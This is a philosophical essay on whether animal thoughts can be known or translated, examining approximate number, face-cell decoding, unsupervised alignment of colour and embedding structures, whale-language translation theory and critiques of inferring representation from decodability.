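In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, Beck (2019) argues that animals think but that we can't know what they are thinking. His *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* starts from two commitments he finds among researchers, that animals have determinate thoughts and that we can't now say what those thoughts are. He considers four explanations for why we can't. Researchers may not have had enough time, animals may be unable to tell us, the contents may be unfamiliar, or the thoughts may not have the format of language. He thinks the last is the most likely.

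Format can be a matter of the vehicle or of how the content is structured, and Beck (2023) notes that the structure of the content shows up in broad patterns in what a thinker can do. Approximate number is a good example. People and many other animals can tell which of two groups is larger without counting. On a common model, a creature that sees n items gets an internal reading that varies around n, with a standard deviation of wn. If it compares groups of n and m items, its chance of picking the larger is

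P = Φ( |n − m| / (w√(n² + m²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

A monkey with w = 0.2 will choose correctly between 20 and 40 dots about 99% of the time, and equally often between 21 and 42, because the ratio is the same. It will be right only 57% of the time with 20 and 21. Anyone who understands the sentences "20 is less than 40" and "21 is less than 42" can also understand "20 is less than 21", because it contains no new parts. The monkey can't reliably compare 20 with 21, so its states don't seem to have a separate part for each number that it can recombine as we recombine words.

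This makes it hard to put the monkey's thought into English. "There are twenty dots" is too precise, because the monkey can hardly tell twenty from twenty-one. "There are about twenty dots" is better, but it leaves out how wide the spread is. A scientist could state the average and the standard deviation, but she would be describing the monkey's thought without expressing it, because the monkey isn't thinking about standard deviations, just as Fido isn't thinking about molecules.

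But people also represent number approximately. If a woman glances at the same dots without counting them, she may be in a state very like the monkey's, with content that neither can put into words. Beck's argument therefore gives us reason to think that some animal thoughts can't be stated in sentences, but it leaves open whether we share them.

Format doesn't explain every difficulty either. We hesitate to say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard because he knows so little about bones, and even if his thoughts were structured like sentences, he would know no more about them. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* argues that we can ascribe only simple thoughts to animals, and that even then our words have connections with other concepts that go beyond anything the animal does.

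Zengiaro (2025), in *For a semiotic of opacity*, goes further than Beck. He argues that an animal's signal has meaning only within that animal's own world of perception and action, and that AI projects that promise to translate animal sounds force them into human categories. In one project, researchers associate artificial whistles with objects such as seaweed and toys, and interpret a dolphin's imitation of a whistle as a request for the object. Zengiaro is right that this interpretation goes beyond the recording. But his argument is so general that it gives little idea of how much any particular translation loses, whereas Beck identifies a specific structure that sentences fail to capture.

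### Similar behaviour, different understanding

Since animals can't tell us what they think, people have long inferred it by analogy with themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Hume argued that because animals behave much as we do when we associate ideas in certain ways, they must associate ideas in similar ways.

Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone attacked this kind of argument in a 2000 paper, which Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* quotes at length. They accept that mental states help cause behaviour in most animals with brains, but doubt that chimpanzees also think about mental states. A man who hides his sandwich when his boss walks in may explain that he didn't want her to know about it. But a chimpanzee that hides fruit from a dominant male may only expect him to take any fruit in front of his face, without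 thinking about what he knows.

Their reinterpretation hypothesis is that deception, grudges and reconciliation evolved long before any animal could think about minds. Humans later acquired this ability and began to explain the old behaviours in terms of what others know and want. Our thoughts about other minds may sometimes affect what we do, but in many cases they may merely describe what we would have done anyway. If so, the man may be wrong about why he hid the sandwich, and his explanation is a poor basis for judging the chimpanzee.

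In experiments in the 1990s, Povinelli and colleagues let young chimpanzees beg for food from one of two people. The chimpanzees preferred someone facing them to someone with her back turned, but they begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see. Other researchers later found that low-ranking chimpanzees go for food that a dominant rival can't see. This suggests chimpanzees understand something about seeing, although a sceptic can still say they have only learned rules about lines of sight.

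The main reply to Povinelli appeals to common descent. People and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor, so if they behave alike in fine detail, they probably inherited the causes of the behaviour along with it. Explaining the same act by thought in one species and by simple learning in the other looks like a double standard. Stich similarly argued that our evolutionary links with higher animals make it hard to believe that beliefs and desires explain our behaviour but not theirs.

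Povinelli and his co-authors anticipate this reply, and their hypothesis is consistent with much of it. They agree that the two species inherited common causes of social behaviour, and claim only that humans added something later. Common descent is therefore good evidence that the species share older states, such as a belief about where the fruit is, but weaker evidence that they share thoughts about what others believe. *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* asks in general whether similar behaviour warrants putting human and animal states into one psychological kind, and says that we need some evidence first. The obvious place to look for it is in tests where the two explanations predict different behaviour.

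### Content as a gloss

Egan's doubts apply to people as much as to animals. Suppose a group of neurons responds to faces, to face-like shapes, and to two dots above a curved line. A scientist will probably say the neurons represent faces, because her readers care about faces. Egan calls this label a gloss. As Heemskerk (2025) explains in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Egan distinguishes the gloss from the theory proper, which specifies the mathematical function the neurons compute, how they compute it, and which features of the environment reliably correlate with their states. Egan thinks the theory proper is enough to explain why the creature succeeds or fails at its task.

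As Heemskerk reconstructs Egan's argument, content could belong to the theory proper only if scientists used it to identify states and some natural relation fixed it, regardless of what was convenient for the scientists. Egan thinks neither condition holds. For example, some cells in the visual system sharpen gradual changes in brightness, which helps to detect edges. She identifies these cells by the function they compute, and that function could stay the same while the content changed.

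Heemskerk accepts both requirements but argues that content sometimes meets them. His evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Le Chang and Doris Tsao studied cells in macaques that respond to faces. They started from 200 photographs of faces and marked the positions of features on them by hand. From these they derived 25 numbers for a face's shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and used another 25 for its appearance, such as the hue and texture of the skin. They then showed the macaques artificial faces with randomly chosen values of all 50 numbers. A cell's response fitted a simple sum,

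r = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀,

where the x's describe the face and the a's are the cell's own weights.

Most cells in one part of the face system had their large weights on shape, while most in another part had them on appearance. As a simplified example, suppose a face is described by two shape numbers followed by two appearance numbers. A shape cell has weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and an appearance cell has weights (0, 0, 2, 1). For the face (3, 1, 0, 2), the shape cell's response is 7 and the appearance cell's is 2. If only the skin changes, giving (3, 1, 4, 2), the shape cell's response stays at 7 and the appearance cell's rises to 10. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the responses of about 200 real cells.

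Heemskerk points out that both kinds of cell perform the same calculation, so Chang and Tsao must distinguish the two by what they represent. The cells' weights do differ mathematically, but he argues that the weights are only a list of numbers until we know which aspect of a face each one goes with, and that we can't explain face recognition without knowing this.

For the natural relation, Heemskerk appeals to what the system can detect and what later stages can decode. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to neurons that treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could use this neuron to tell green from blue, but the rest of the brain could not, so the difference isn't part of what the neuron represents to the system. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao only hypothesise that the macaque's brain decodes faces as they did,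 and that this still needs testing.

Egan could answer that her theory proper already includes the facts about which features correlate with which responses. Heemskerk thinks those facts are too broad to be content, because faces also correlate with hands, which don't help a macaque recognise a face. He seems right that an explanation needs to identify the features the system uses. Whether to call those features content or part of the environment may be partly terminological.

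Even if Heemskerk is right about this, he does not defend everyday labels such as "face". Chang and Tsao give "shape" a technical definition but never define "face", so Heemskerk agrees with Egan that calling these cells representations of faces is only a gloss.

### Sceptical readings of the leopard decoder

If Davidson is right, the decoder's sentence can't report a belief, however accurately it tracks what the macaque sees. His view is harder to apply to the language model, because it produces language but has not learned to compare its reactions to leopards with anyone else's.

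For Stich, whether a sentence describes a thought well enough depends on the purpose of the description. A ranger who wants to know whether the vervets have noticed a leopard can accept "a leopard is near", because they will behave much like a person who thinks a leopard is near. That description isn't good enough for a biologist who wants to know whether vervets distinguish leopards from lions. If someone asks whether a vervet's thought is the same as the woman's, and gives no reason for asking, Stich would say that the question has no definite answer.

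Beck's concern would also apply to the word "near" if the macaque represents distance as it represents number. The animal might then have a rough estimate of how far away the leopard is, without any boundary between near and far. The woman's vision might give her a similar estimate, so the two could share something that the sentence describes inaccurately.

Povinelli's hypothesis raises the least doubt about this sentence, because a vervet that flees can believe a predator is near without thinking about minds. His doubts would be much more serious if the decoder printed "the others don't know that a leopard is near".

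Egan would treat "leopard" as a gloss in all three cases. Two laboratories could label the same recordings "leopard" and "spotted predator" without disagreeing about how the brain works. Heemskerk would want the decoder's output in technical terms, such as measurements of spots and outlines, and would include only those that the rest of the system can decode. Researchers could compare those measurements between the woman and the macaque, but the result would be a list of visual features, which is not what either the woman or the macaque believes when a leopard is near.

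## Whether decoding assumes the sameness it reports

A decoder that prints "a leopard is near" for both a woman and a macaque may offer only circular evidence against the sceptics, because the researchers supplied those words when they trained it.

As an argument about supervised decoding, the objection runs:

1. A supervised decoder can return only the labels it was trained on, or descriptions built from them.
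2. Those labels express human contents, because people chose them.
3. Researchers use the same labels for the person as for the animal or machine.
4. Using a label for both assumes that both can have the content it expresses.
5. So when the decoder returns one label for both, it only repeats a sameness that the researchers had already assumed.

### How far the objection succeeds

The claim about vocabulary is mostly right. A decoder trained on vervets that have seen leopards, eagles and snakes would print one of those three words even if a vervet smelled a rival troop. Even Horikawa's method, which composes new sentences, is limited to English. But a fixed vocabulary doesn't guarantee a good score. If the vervet's signals carried no information about the three predators, the decoder would do no better than guessing on new recordings.

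It is less clear that the labels express human contents. In a training set, "leopard" records what was on the screen, and for a single photograph "picture 17" would work just as well. In the experiment on macaque face cells, the labels were 50 measurements of a face, which people are unlikely to think of when they see one. But people do decide which pictures get the same label. If they label leopards and lions differently, they draw a distinction that a vervet may not draw.

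Researchers can also use different labels for different subjects. For a vervet, they can try separate labels for leopards and lions, then check whether a decoder can tell the two apart from the vervet's signals. They can also train a decoder on some individuals and test it on others. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers used a model trained on other people's brain activity to predict the colour a person was seeing. The prediction would have failed if each brain responded to colours in its own way.

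The weakest premise is that a shared label assumes a shared content. A researcher who labels a macaque's recording "leopard" claims only that the macaque was looking at a picture of a leopard, which is true whatever the macaque was thinking. If the label means only that, the experiment isn't circular, but a successful decoder shows only that the macaque's signals carry information about such pictures. The reasoning becomes circular when the researcher concludes that the macaque thinks what the woman thinks, because this treats "leopard" as the name of a thought they share, which the experiment hasn't tested.

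### The thermometer's circle

The makers of the first thermometers faced a similar problem, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they would have had to compare its volume with its temperature. But measuring temperature required a thermometer, and every thermometer relied on a liquid or gas whose expansion was just as uncertain.

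Early thermometer makers marked the level of the mercury in freezing water and again in boiling water, assuming that water always boils at the same temperature. Eighteenth-century investigators used thermometers that relied on this assumption to discover that it was partly wrong. A thermometer could give different readings in different vessels of boiling water, even when the air pressure was the same. The temperature of the steam above the water was steadier, so they used the steam instead.

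In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer by a rule that Chang calls comparability. If a type is reliable, all thermometers of that type should agree under the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points, where their makers had set them to agree, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed much better. Regnault could therefore prefer air without first assuming that it expands evenly.

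The best reply to the circularity argument, drawn from this history, is that a measure may start by assuming two things are the same if its later results could show that they aren't.

To apply a test like Regnault's to the leopard decoders, researchers might train two decoders on the woman's brain activity, one while she looks at leopards and other animals and one while she hears them. They would do the same with the macaque, then test each subject's decoders on new recordings made as that subject sees and hears unfamiliar animals. Suppose the woman's two decoders nearly always agree, while the macaque's agree about leopards but disagree about lions. The label "leopard" would then seem to pick out one state in her and two different states in the macaque. Mistakes could also reveal a difference hidden by the shared label, for example if the woman's decoder confuses leopards with cheetahs while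 the macaque's confuses them with dappled logs.

The comparison with thermometers has a limit. A physicist can put two thermometers in one bath and wait until they reach the same temperature. But when a woman and a macaque look at the same leopard, we can't assume they are in the same mental state, because that is what we are trying to find out. A method that doesn't begin by pairing their responses would therefore help.

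### Matching by distances alone

Representational similarity analysis requires the experimenter to know which response in one system goes with which in the other. In unsupervised alignment, researchers instead use only the distances within each system and search for the pairing that makes the two sets agree best.

A common way to do this is Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Take any two items in the first system and note how far apart they are. Then find the items matched to them in the second system, note the distance between those, and square the difference between the two distances. The best matching is the one that gives the smallest total over all such pairs. In symbols, it is the matching Γ that achieves

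GW = min over Γ of Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γᵢₖ is how much of item i the matching assigns to item k. With n items in each system, each item has a total weight of 1/n, all of which must be matched, so no item is left out. The matching can split an item, for instance by assigning half of "leopard" to one item in the second system and half to another.

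Relations alone may not settle the answer. The diagram shows four things a woman has in mind, spaced by how different they are to her, and four unlabelled states of a macaque that happen to have exactly the same distances between them.

```
leopard ---- 4 ---- log        w ---- 4 ---- y
   |                 |         |             |
   3                 3         3             3
   |                 |         |             |
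 lion ------ 4 ---- rock       x ---- 4 ---- z
```

Every diagonal entry is 5. The woman's items can be paired one to one with the macaque's states in 24 ways, and the table gives the mismatch for five of them.

| Pairing | w | x | y | z | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | leopard | lion | log | rock | 0 |
| Turned upside down | lion | leopard | rock | log | 0 |
| Reversed left to right | log | rock | leopard | lion | 0 |
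| Both | rock | log | lion | leopard | 0 |
| Only lion and log swapped | leopard | log | lion | rock | 0.5 |

The first four pairings are equally good, and two of them match the woman's animals with what may be the macaque's logs and rocks. More data about these four items wouldn't help, because a rectangle looks the same after each of these changes.

Another item can break the tie. Suppose a cheetah lies directly above the leopard in the diagram, at a distance of 1, which puts it 4 from the lion, about 4.1 from the log and about 5.7 from the rock. If the macaque has a fifth state with the same distances, only one pairing preserves every distance. For a similar reason, Lässig identified scrambled output units more accurately as he added units. Real measurements are noisy, though, so an arrangement that is only roughly symmetrical can still produce the wrong pairing.

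As with Lässig's networks, even a unique pairing doesn't show what the states are about. If w, x, y and z were four towns at the corners of a rectangle, they would match the woman's four items perfectly.

### Typical and atypical colour vision

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used this method to compare 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble telling red from green. Participants judged how different pairs of colours looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and compared groups instead of individuals.

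For each comparison, they ran 200 searches and kept the matching that aligned the two sets of distances most closely. They used the colour names only afterwards, to score that matching. They repeated each kind of comparison with 20 random pairs of groups, and the table gives the averages. The last column gives the ordinary correlation between the two sets of distances for one pair of groups, calculated with the colours already paired.

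| Groups compared | Best match correct | Correct colour in top five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

The typical and colour-blind groups' structures had a correlation of 0.66, but matching their colours without labels almost entirely failed, probably because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind group. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues found that structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the two groups largely share a structure.

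This is the kind of failure that the thermometer reply requires. The researchers didn't assume that one group's red corresponds to the other's, and the method found a good match in some cases and almost none in another. But a failed match doesn't mean that the two groups share nothing, since their structures are alike in many ways. Even when both groups had typical vision, the method matched about half the colours to the wrong partner, though the right one usually ranked close behind. So if sharing required a perfect match, two random groups of people with typical vision wouldn't meet the requirement either.

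Kawakita and colleagues regard matching colour structures as necessary for two people to have the same colour experiences, but not sufficient. The philosopher Keith Allen explains why in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Seeing only red differently would change its relations to other colours, but one person could see every colour differently from another while those relations stayed the same. The same problem arises for content, as in the example of the four towns.

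Results from language models show that a match may establish little. Kawakita and colleagues report that, in other work with the same method, colour similarities from a large language model matched those of people with typical vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compared the language model GPT-4 with colour-blind people, and only 1.08% of the colours matched, despite a correlation of 0.67. By this measure, GPT-4 is closer to people with typical vision than colour-blind people are. This is probably because it learned from what people have written about colours, and most of those people have typical vision.

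Two systems can also match at one level of detail and not at another. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by sight with how they described them in words. The two structures agreed on broad categories of material but not on individual items. We would expect the same pattern if a woman and a vervet both separated predators from harmless animals but divided up the predators differently.

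Researchers can also build sameness into the comparison before the matching begins. *Bridging subjective and neural state transitions in the rubber hand illusion* used Gromov-Wasserstein matching to compare brain recordings with what people said in interviews about the illusion, in which a rubber hand comes to feel like one's own. The researchers sorted the recordings into as many states as the participants had described, so the two sets had the same number of states by design.

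### Do networks converge?

Artificial networks allow much larger tests. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models usually give the same passage entirely different lists. Its method, vec2vec, translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same passage embedded by both models.

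They computed embeddings for a million short passages with one model and for a different million with another. They then trained a network to convert each model's embeddings into a common format and back out into either model's format. The training rewarded four things:

- **Realism:** another network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from genuine embeddings.
- **Reconstruction:** an embedding put into the common format and returned to its own space comes out almost unchanged.
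- **Round trips:** an embedding translated into the other space and back comes out almost unchanged.
- **Relations:** passages that are close together before translation are close together afterwards.

To test each vec2vec translation, the researchers checked whether it was closer to the true embedding of the same passage than to the embeddings of 8,191 other passages. It was closer in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the models. When the models came from different families, Gromov-Wasserstein matching got almost none right, even though it was given embeddings of the same passages. For one pair of models, vec2vec's accuracy also fell to about zero when the researchers left out either the round trips or the relations.

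Jha and colleagues take their results as evidence for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that the representations of modern networks are converging. In the stronger version, networks trained on the same kind of data for the same objective converge so closely that we can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples. The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) translates with linear transformations, which are much simpler than vec2vec's networks.

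If the strong hypothesis held for minds in general, the circularity argument would matter much less, because we could find out what two minds share without giving them common labels. But vec2vec was applied to models and texts that already had a great deal in common. The models had learned from human writing, and all the passages were in English and came from one collection of questions and Wikipedia text. The method matched the ways two systems encode English and did not test whether they deal with the same subjects.

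Translation was also less accurate when the texts or the models had less in common. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records, accuracy for models from different families ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, translations into its space were right at most 35% of the time, although one translation out of it reached 72%.

Training was unreliable too. Within a fixed training budget, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded for models from different families, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but someone translating an unknown system would need a way to recognise a good run without knowing the answers. The method also needed a lot of data. Accuracy was about 1% with 10,000 embeddings from one of the models and reached 81% with 50,000. For comparison, Price and colleagues had 235 vervet calls.

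Other researchers describe a more limited convergence. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, found that models trained only on images and models trained only on text are partially aligned, most strongly in their middle and later layers. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) could often match image and text representations without paired examples, but they developed a way to select sets of items for which matching was likely to succeed, and success on such a set is little evidence of success on an arbitrary one.

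The sharpest criticism concerns how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) argue that bigger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still tended to have the same items as close neighbours, but not the same distances between them. On this evidence, two networks might both put leopards next to lions but arrange other animals quite differently.

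Even full convergence among these networks would be weak evidence about animals. The networks may resemble each other because they were all trained on photographs and text that people made. A macaque learns from what it sees and does, and it might or might not arrive at the same structure.

### The mermaid's translation

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) consider a case where the two sides have much less in common. They ask when we could translate sperm whale sounds into English without any translated examples, even though whales don't discuss what most English texts are about.

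They first have to define a correct translation. They imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' language, and count a translation as correct if she would give it. Whales use echoes to find their way, and English may lack words for what they communicate about this. In that case, the mermaid might say only "something about echolocation".

The theory then needs two main assumptions. One is that the mermaid's way of translating is among the candidates the computer considers. The other is that we have a prior, written ρ, that scores how plausible any English text would be as a translation from whale. A language model could supply the scores. For example, GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father". If x₁ to xₘ are the recorded messages and f is a candidate translator, the computer chooses the f that maximises

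ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

A candidate that mixed up mothers and fathers would produce many unlikely sentences and lose to one that didn't.

An example with fish shows how this can work without a dictionary. We have three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". We also know four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans).

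"Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence and "eat" is in every English one, so they probably correspond. Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so "siarc" should mean shark. The only other animal mentioned with "siarc" is "eog", which must be salmon, and that leaves "bennog" for herring. This is roughly the right translation.

Without the sentences about sharks eating sharks, the Welsh would describe only one animal that eats a second, which eats a third. In English, that could be sharks, salmon and herring, or equally salmon, herring and mysidacea. As with the rectangle, one extra relation distinguishes between translations that would otherwise fit equally well.

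### The error bound

Goldwasser and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. They represent each language's knowledge as a network of things with arrows between them, such as an arrow from sharks to salmon for "eats". Each sentence describes one arrow. If the arrows are random and the translator works thing by thing, then with a probability of at least 99% the share of sentences it gets wrong is at most

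O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **n** is the number of things in the English network.
- **r** is the number of things in the whales' network, all of which are also in the English one.
- **d** is the average number of arrows per thing, a rough measure of how complex the language is.
- **α** is the agreement between the networks, from just above 0 to 1. At 1, they have the same arrows between all the things they share.
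- **m** is the number of whale sentences we have recorded.
- **O** means that the bound holds up to some constant factor.

In the full version of the theorem, the average number of arrows per thing in the whales' own network replaces d, so the relevant quantity is the richness of their language.

Quadrupling the number of recordings halves the second part of the bound. The first part stays the same, because more recordings can't remove some ambiguities. If three kinds of animal each eat the next in a circle, for example, we can rotate their names without changing any of the facts. Doubling the number of arrows per thing halves the first part, while halving the agreement quadruples it. More complex languages should therefore be easier to translate, given enough recordings.

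The guarantee is loose. If a whale network has 10,000 things, each linked to about half the others, and agrees perfectly with an English network of the same size, the constants in the full theorem still give a guaranteed maximum error of about 47%, even with unlimited recordings. So the theorem is more useful for showing what makes translation easier than for predicting how well it will work. In small simulations with made-up languages, Goldwasser and colleagues also found that more complex languages were easier to translate.

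### Where charity enters

The prior serves as a principle of charity by making the computer prefer translations in which the whales say things we would find plausible. The agreement α measures how much this preference is justified. As α approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for whales whose view of the world is unrelated to ours.

More data can't outweigh this prior the way they could an ordinary one, because the recordings come without translations and only the prior can rank the candidate translations. More recordings give the computer more translations to score, but no independent way to check the scores. In this respect the prior is much closer to Davidson's principle of charity than to an ordinary starting guess.

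Limiting the candidates has a different role, closer to Lewis's preference for natural groupings. If a translator could assign any English sentence to any whale message, some candidate would translate the messages as a zoology textbook, whatever the whales were communicating. Goldwasser and colleagues show, using another model of language, that accurate translation requires a translator that is simple compared with the language. Requiring this simplicity rules out most of these contrived candidates, but we have to hope it doesn't also rule out the mermaid's translator.

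The theory therefore shows how to find a correct translation if one exists, but it doesn't establish that one exists. Positing the mermaid assumes that whales and people can share contents. A sceptic such as Beck would doubt that she could translate at all, and Quine would expect several mermaids to disagree without any of them being wrong. If even the best translator produced nonsense, we would know that some assumption had failed, but not which. Fluent English wouldn't prove that the translation was correct, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

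Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried unsupervised translation on a code that two artificial agents developed while being trained on a game. In the game, one agent sees a photograph and sends a message of six symbols, and the other uses the message to pick the photograph out of ten. The researchers trained a system to translate the code into English using the agents' messages and a separate set of English captions, with no message paired with a caption.

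The translations usually got the main objects right but missed finer details. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the wording matches human captions, translations from the best type of game scored 9.2, compared with 0.07 for a random baseline. But the captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents played with, so the agents' messages and the captions were about the same things. The agents' visual network had also been trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs that people had sorted into categories, so the agents had access to human categories before they sent any messages.

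### When translation is guaranteed

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask instead what would guarantee that one agent's concepts translate into another's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

Suppose a bush hides the middle of an animal, so that its head shows on one side and its tail on the other. Call the head X₁, the tail X₂ and the woman's idea of the species Λ. Her latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

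- **Mediation:** once we know the species, the head tells us nothing more about the tail, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either end of the animal is enough to identify the species, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Suppose the macaque has a latent that meets the mediation condition, so that it fully explains why certain heads go with certain tails. Once we know its value, the head and tail are independent. But we can still tell the species from either one. Two independent things can't both reveal the same fact unless that fact is already determined, so the macaque's latent must determine the species. If both latents meet both conditions, each can be worked out from the other. Wentworth and Lorell show that similar results hold when the conditions are only approximately true.

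This argument derives a shared distinction instead of assuming one, so it answers the circularity argument better than a shared label does. But it requires both agents to make the same predictions about the same observations. A woman and a macaque looking at the same bush might roughly do so, but the argument is much harder to apply to a language model that has only read about leopards. The macaque's latent might also contain more than the species, such as whether the animal looks hungry, so the woman may not be able to work out all of it from hers.

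### A test that could go either way

Researchers could test whether using shared labels obscures a difference by analysing the same recordings in two ways. They would record the responses of people and macaques to several hundred scenes, including leopards, lions and dappled logs. They would train ordinary decoders with shared labels, and separately try to align the two species' responses without using information about which scene produced which response.

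Three checks would make a successful alignment convincing. Searches from different starting points should arrive at the same matching, since otherwise some symmetry remains. The method should fail on groups known to differ, as it did for typical and colour-blind people. A matching found with half the scenes should also predict how the two species group the other half.

If the alignment succeeded, the researchers' choice of labels could not explain the common structure. If it failed while the labelled decoders succeeded, both species' signals would carry information about leopards, but their structure would give no evidence that a leopard has the same place in both minds. For a language model, the researchers would also need a comparison with a network that had learned from unlabelled video and had never processed human descriptions. Otherwise, a match might show only that the model had learned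 how people talk about leopards.

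## Whether the content comes from the system or from the decoder

Suppose a decoder prints "a leopard is near" from recordings of a macaque's brain activity as it looks at a photograph of a leopard. The macaque's brain may already have recognised the leopard, in which case the decoder only puts the result into words. But the recordings may contain only a detailed trace of the picture, and the decoder may be what recognised the leopard.

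### From decodable to represented

Neuroscientists often assume that if they can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum. They find it in both experiments and reviews, and argue that it is false.

They make the familiar objection that representing something takes more than carrying information about it. They also object that researchers rarely know which information a decoder has used.

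In Ritchie and colleagues' reconstruction, the case for the dictum rests on a similarity between linear decoders and neurons, which can both weight their inputs and add them up. So if a linear decoder can tell leopards from logs, the information seems to be in a form that the next neuron could use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that the decoder may use quite different weights from the neuron. They call linear decoders "informationally greedy" because these decoders use any difference that separates the training examples, whether or not the brain uses it.

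Their main evidence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neurons there respond to edges at particular angles, and neurons that respond to similar angles sit together in columns. In people, the columns are about as wide as the smallest cube of tissue that a typical scan measures, so the scan should blur them together. Yet decoders can identify from a scan which way a pattern of stripes is tilted. V1 is one of the best-understood parts of the brain, but nobody is sure what the decoder is picking up. Researchers have proposed that the scanner samples the columns unevenly, that V1 has a bias in its layout, or that the outer edges of the stimulus leave a trace.

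A high score can also mislead about which brain area encodes the content. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1's cells are sensitive to motion at all. Yet in one experiment, decoders identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. In part of the macaque's face system, single-neuron recordings show that the cells distinguish individual faces, but a decoder applied to brain scans of the same area could not tell the faces apart.

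Researchers can strengthen the inference by connecting decoding to behaviour. In an experiment that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. Early visual areas carried information about the category of shape whether or not people answered correctly. A later area, the lateral occipital cortex, carried it only when they answered correctly, which suggests that their answers depended on that area. But an area can predict behaviour just because it correlates with the information the brain uses, even if it doesn't supply that information. Such an area would meet Harding's information condition but not her use condition.

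The decoder may even use a different representational scheme from the brain. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that recovered the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. Decoding succeeded because a systematic rule connects the two notations. Similarly, a rule could connect a macaque's brain states to the word "leopard" even if the macaque had nothing like our concept of a leopard.

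### A mapping for every content

If it is enough that some rule exists, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Hilary Putnam gave an extreme version of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that any ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a rock's exact physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so the rock passes through successive states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If a program alternates between two states, A and B, we can use "A" for s₁ or s₃ and "B" for s₂ or s₄. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program does. If A meant that a leopard is near and B meant that none is, the rock would have thoughts about leopards.

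Putnam was arguing against the idea that having a mind consists in running the right program. Chalmers and others replied that his mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A computer running the program would also have responded correctly if it had received different inputs, but the mapping doesn't specify what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

Decoding experiments meet part of this demand, because researchers test a decoder on recordings that weren't used to train it. But a related problem remains even under strict tests. Researchers who study artificial networks often use a standard called causal abstraction, which covers what a network would do if it were changed as well as what it did. They look for a map from the network's activations to an algorithm's variables, such that changing an activation affects the network as changing the matching variable would affect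 the algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, for any network and any algorithm there is a map under which the network counts as implementing the algorithm. So if the map can be as complicated as we like, meeting the standard tells us nothing about the network.

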